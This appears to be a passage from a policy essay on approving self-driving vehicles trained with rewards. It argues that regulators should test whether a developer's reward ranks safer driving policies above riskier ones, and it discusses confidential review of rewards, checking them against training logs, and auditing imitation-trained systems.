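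In 2021, Russia took a similar view of AI in general, arguing that AI is software and therefore a design feature, for which regulators should write no design requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Liu and colleagues have a different reason for treating the vehicle as a black box, which is that a test that needs no knowledge of the system's internals can be applied equally to every manufacturer's vehicle.

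These arguments are strong for a single version that will never change, but weaker for a vehicle that receives regular updates. Suppose a company gains approval for policy C and then continues training with the penalty of 1 million. If training finds policy A, the developers would see the company's score rise by 3.7%, even though the crash rate had increased tenfold.

A full retest would reveal this, since A would crash about 25 times in 1.5 million km. A shorter retest might not, because A has a 71% chance of completing the equivalent of 20,000 km of ordinary driving without a crash. The value of checking the reward therefore depends on how thoroughly the authority tests each update.

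In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a management system that covers data, model development, verification and change control. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. If regulators accept this, they will rely more on the developer's process and less on tests of each version. That process should then include a check that the reward function scores safer policies higher.

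The same problem arises before approval, when a developer has several candidate networks and submits the one with the highest return. If the reward ranks A above C, the developer would submit A and discard C, the safer policy. Approval tests might reject A, but they can't recover C because the developer never submitted it.

A reward may also help an auditor anticipate behaviour that the tests didn't cover. If a policy can earn a higher reward by saving time while crashing more often, training favours the faster choice wherever that trade-off appears. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a set of hard scenarios may miss the situations that matter. But the reward alone is a poor predictor of behaviour in new situations. Gigaflow and the Tartu policies ran red lights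 at very different rates, although their traffic-light rewards were similar, as far as is known.

A vehicle with convincing crash-rate evidence should not also have to pass a separate test of its reward, but its developer should still have to disclose and explain any reversed pairs. Where an authority permits updates with only limited retesting, a clear and uncorrected misranking should be enough for it to withhold that permission, because the next round of training may move the vehicle towards the worse policy.

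### Keeping the reward confidential

Companies may not want competitors to read their reward functions, which contain commercially valuable choices. In its consultations, NHTSA already accepts a complete confidential document together with a redacted public version. An approval authority could likewise inspect the whole reward function and publish only the list of pairs and their order.

A developer could also give a laboratory a sealed program that takes a recorded drive and outputs its return. But if the reward is a weighted sum of nine known terms, the laboratory could calculate all nine weights from the returns of nine suitably different drives. A program that outputs only which of two drives has the higher return would reveal much less, and it would be enough to test the crash pairs. It would not be enough to calculate a break-even penalty, so the authority itself needs the numerical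 returns.

The authority also has to know that the submitted reward is the one the developer used. It can pick some drives from the training logs, calculate their returns with the submitted formula and compare these with the logged returns. A developer could in theory falsify the logs, but the comparison would expose most honest mistakes, such as submitting an old set of weights.

This is more complicated when a supplier provides the driving system, because the company that sells the car may never have seen the reward. Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, with the supplier responsible for part of the evidence. In its paper, it warns about withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. Letting the supplier send its reward record directly to the authority would solve the problem of withheld information, but legal responsibility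 would still be unclear.

### Systems with no explicit reward

Many driving systems learn by imitation and have no reward function. They may still depend on a ranking that the auditor can test, such as the score a planner uses to choose a path or the reward used to train a teacher network.

A pure imitation system's loss measures how far its actions differ from the recorded human's. An auditor can rank policies by this loss and compare the order with their crash rates, but should expect rare dangers to have very little effect on the loss. Braking half a second late once in an hour of driving affects about 0.014% of the recording. Unless the developer gives such moments extra weight, a policy with this fault can have almost the same loss as one without it.

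Japan has asked the UN group to consider special provisions for end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to see, reproduce and trace after an accident. A written reward would give investigators at least one part of such a system that they can read. If there is no written reward, the auditor can ask how the developer decided that the latest version was better than the one before. The developer may have used a benchmark score, a count of safety-driver interventions or a vote among engineers. If the developer used a number, the auditor can use it to rank the stored policies and compare that ranking with their crash rates. If engineers decided by watching drives, the auditor can show them drives from the stored policies without saying which policy produced each one, and compare their choices with the crash rates.
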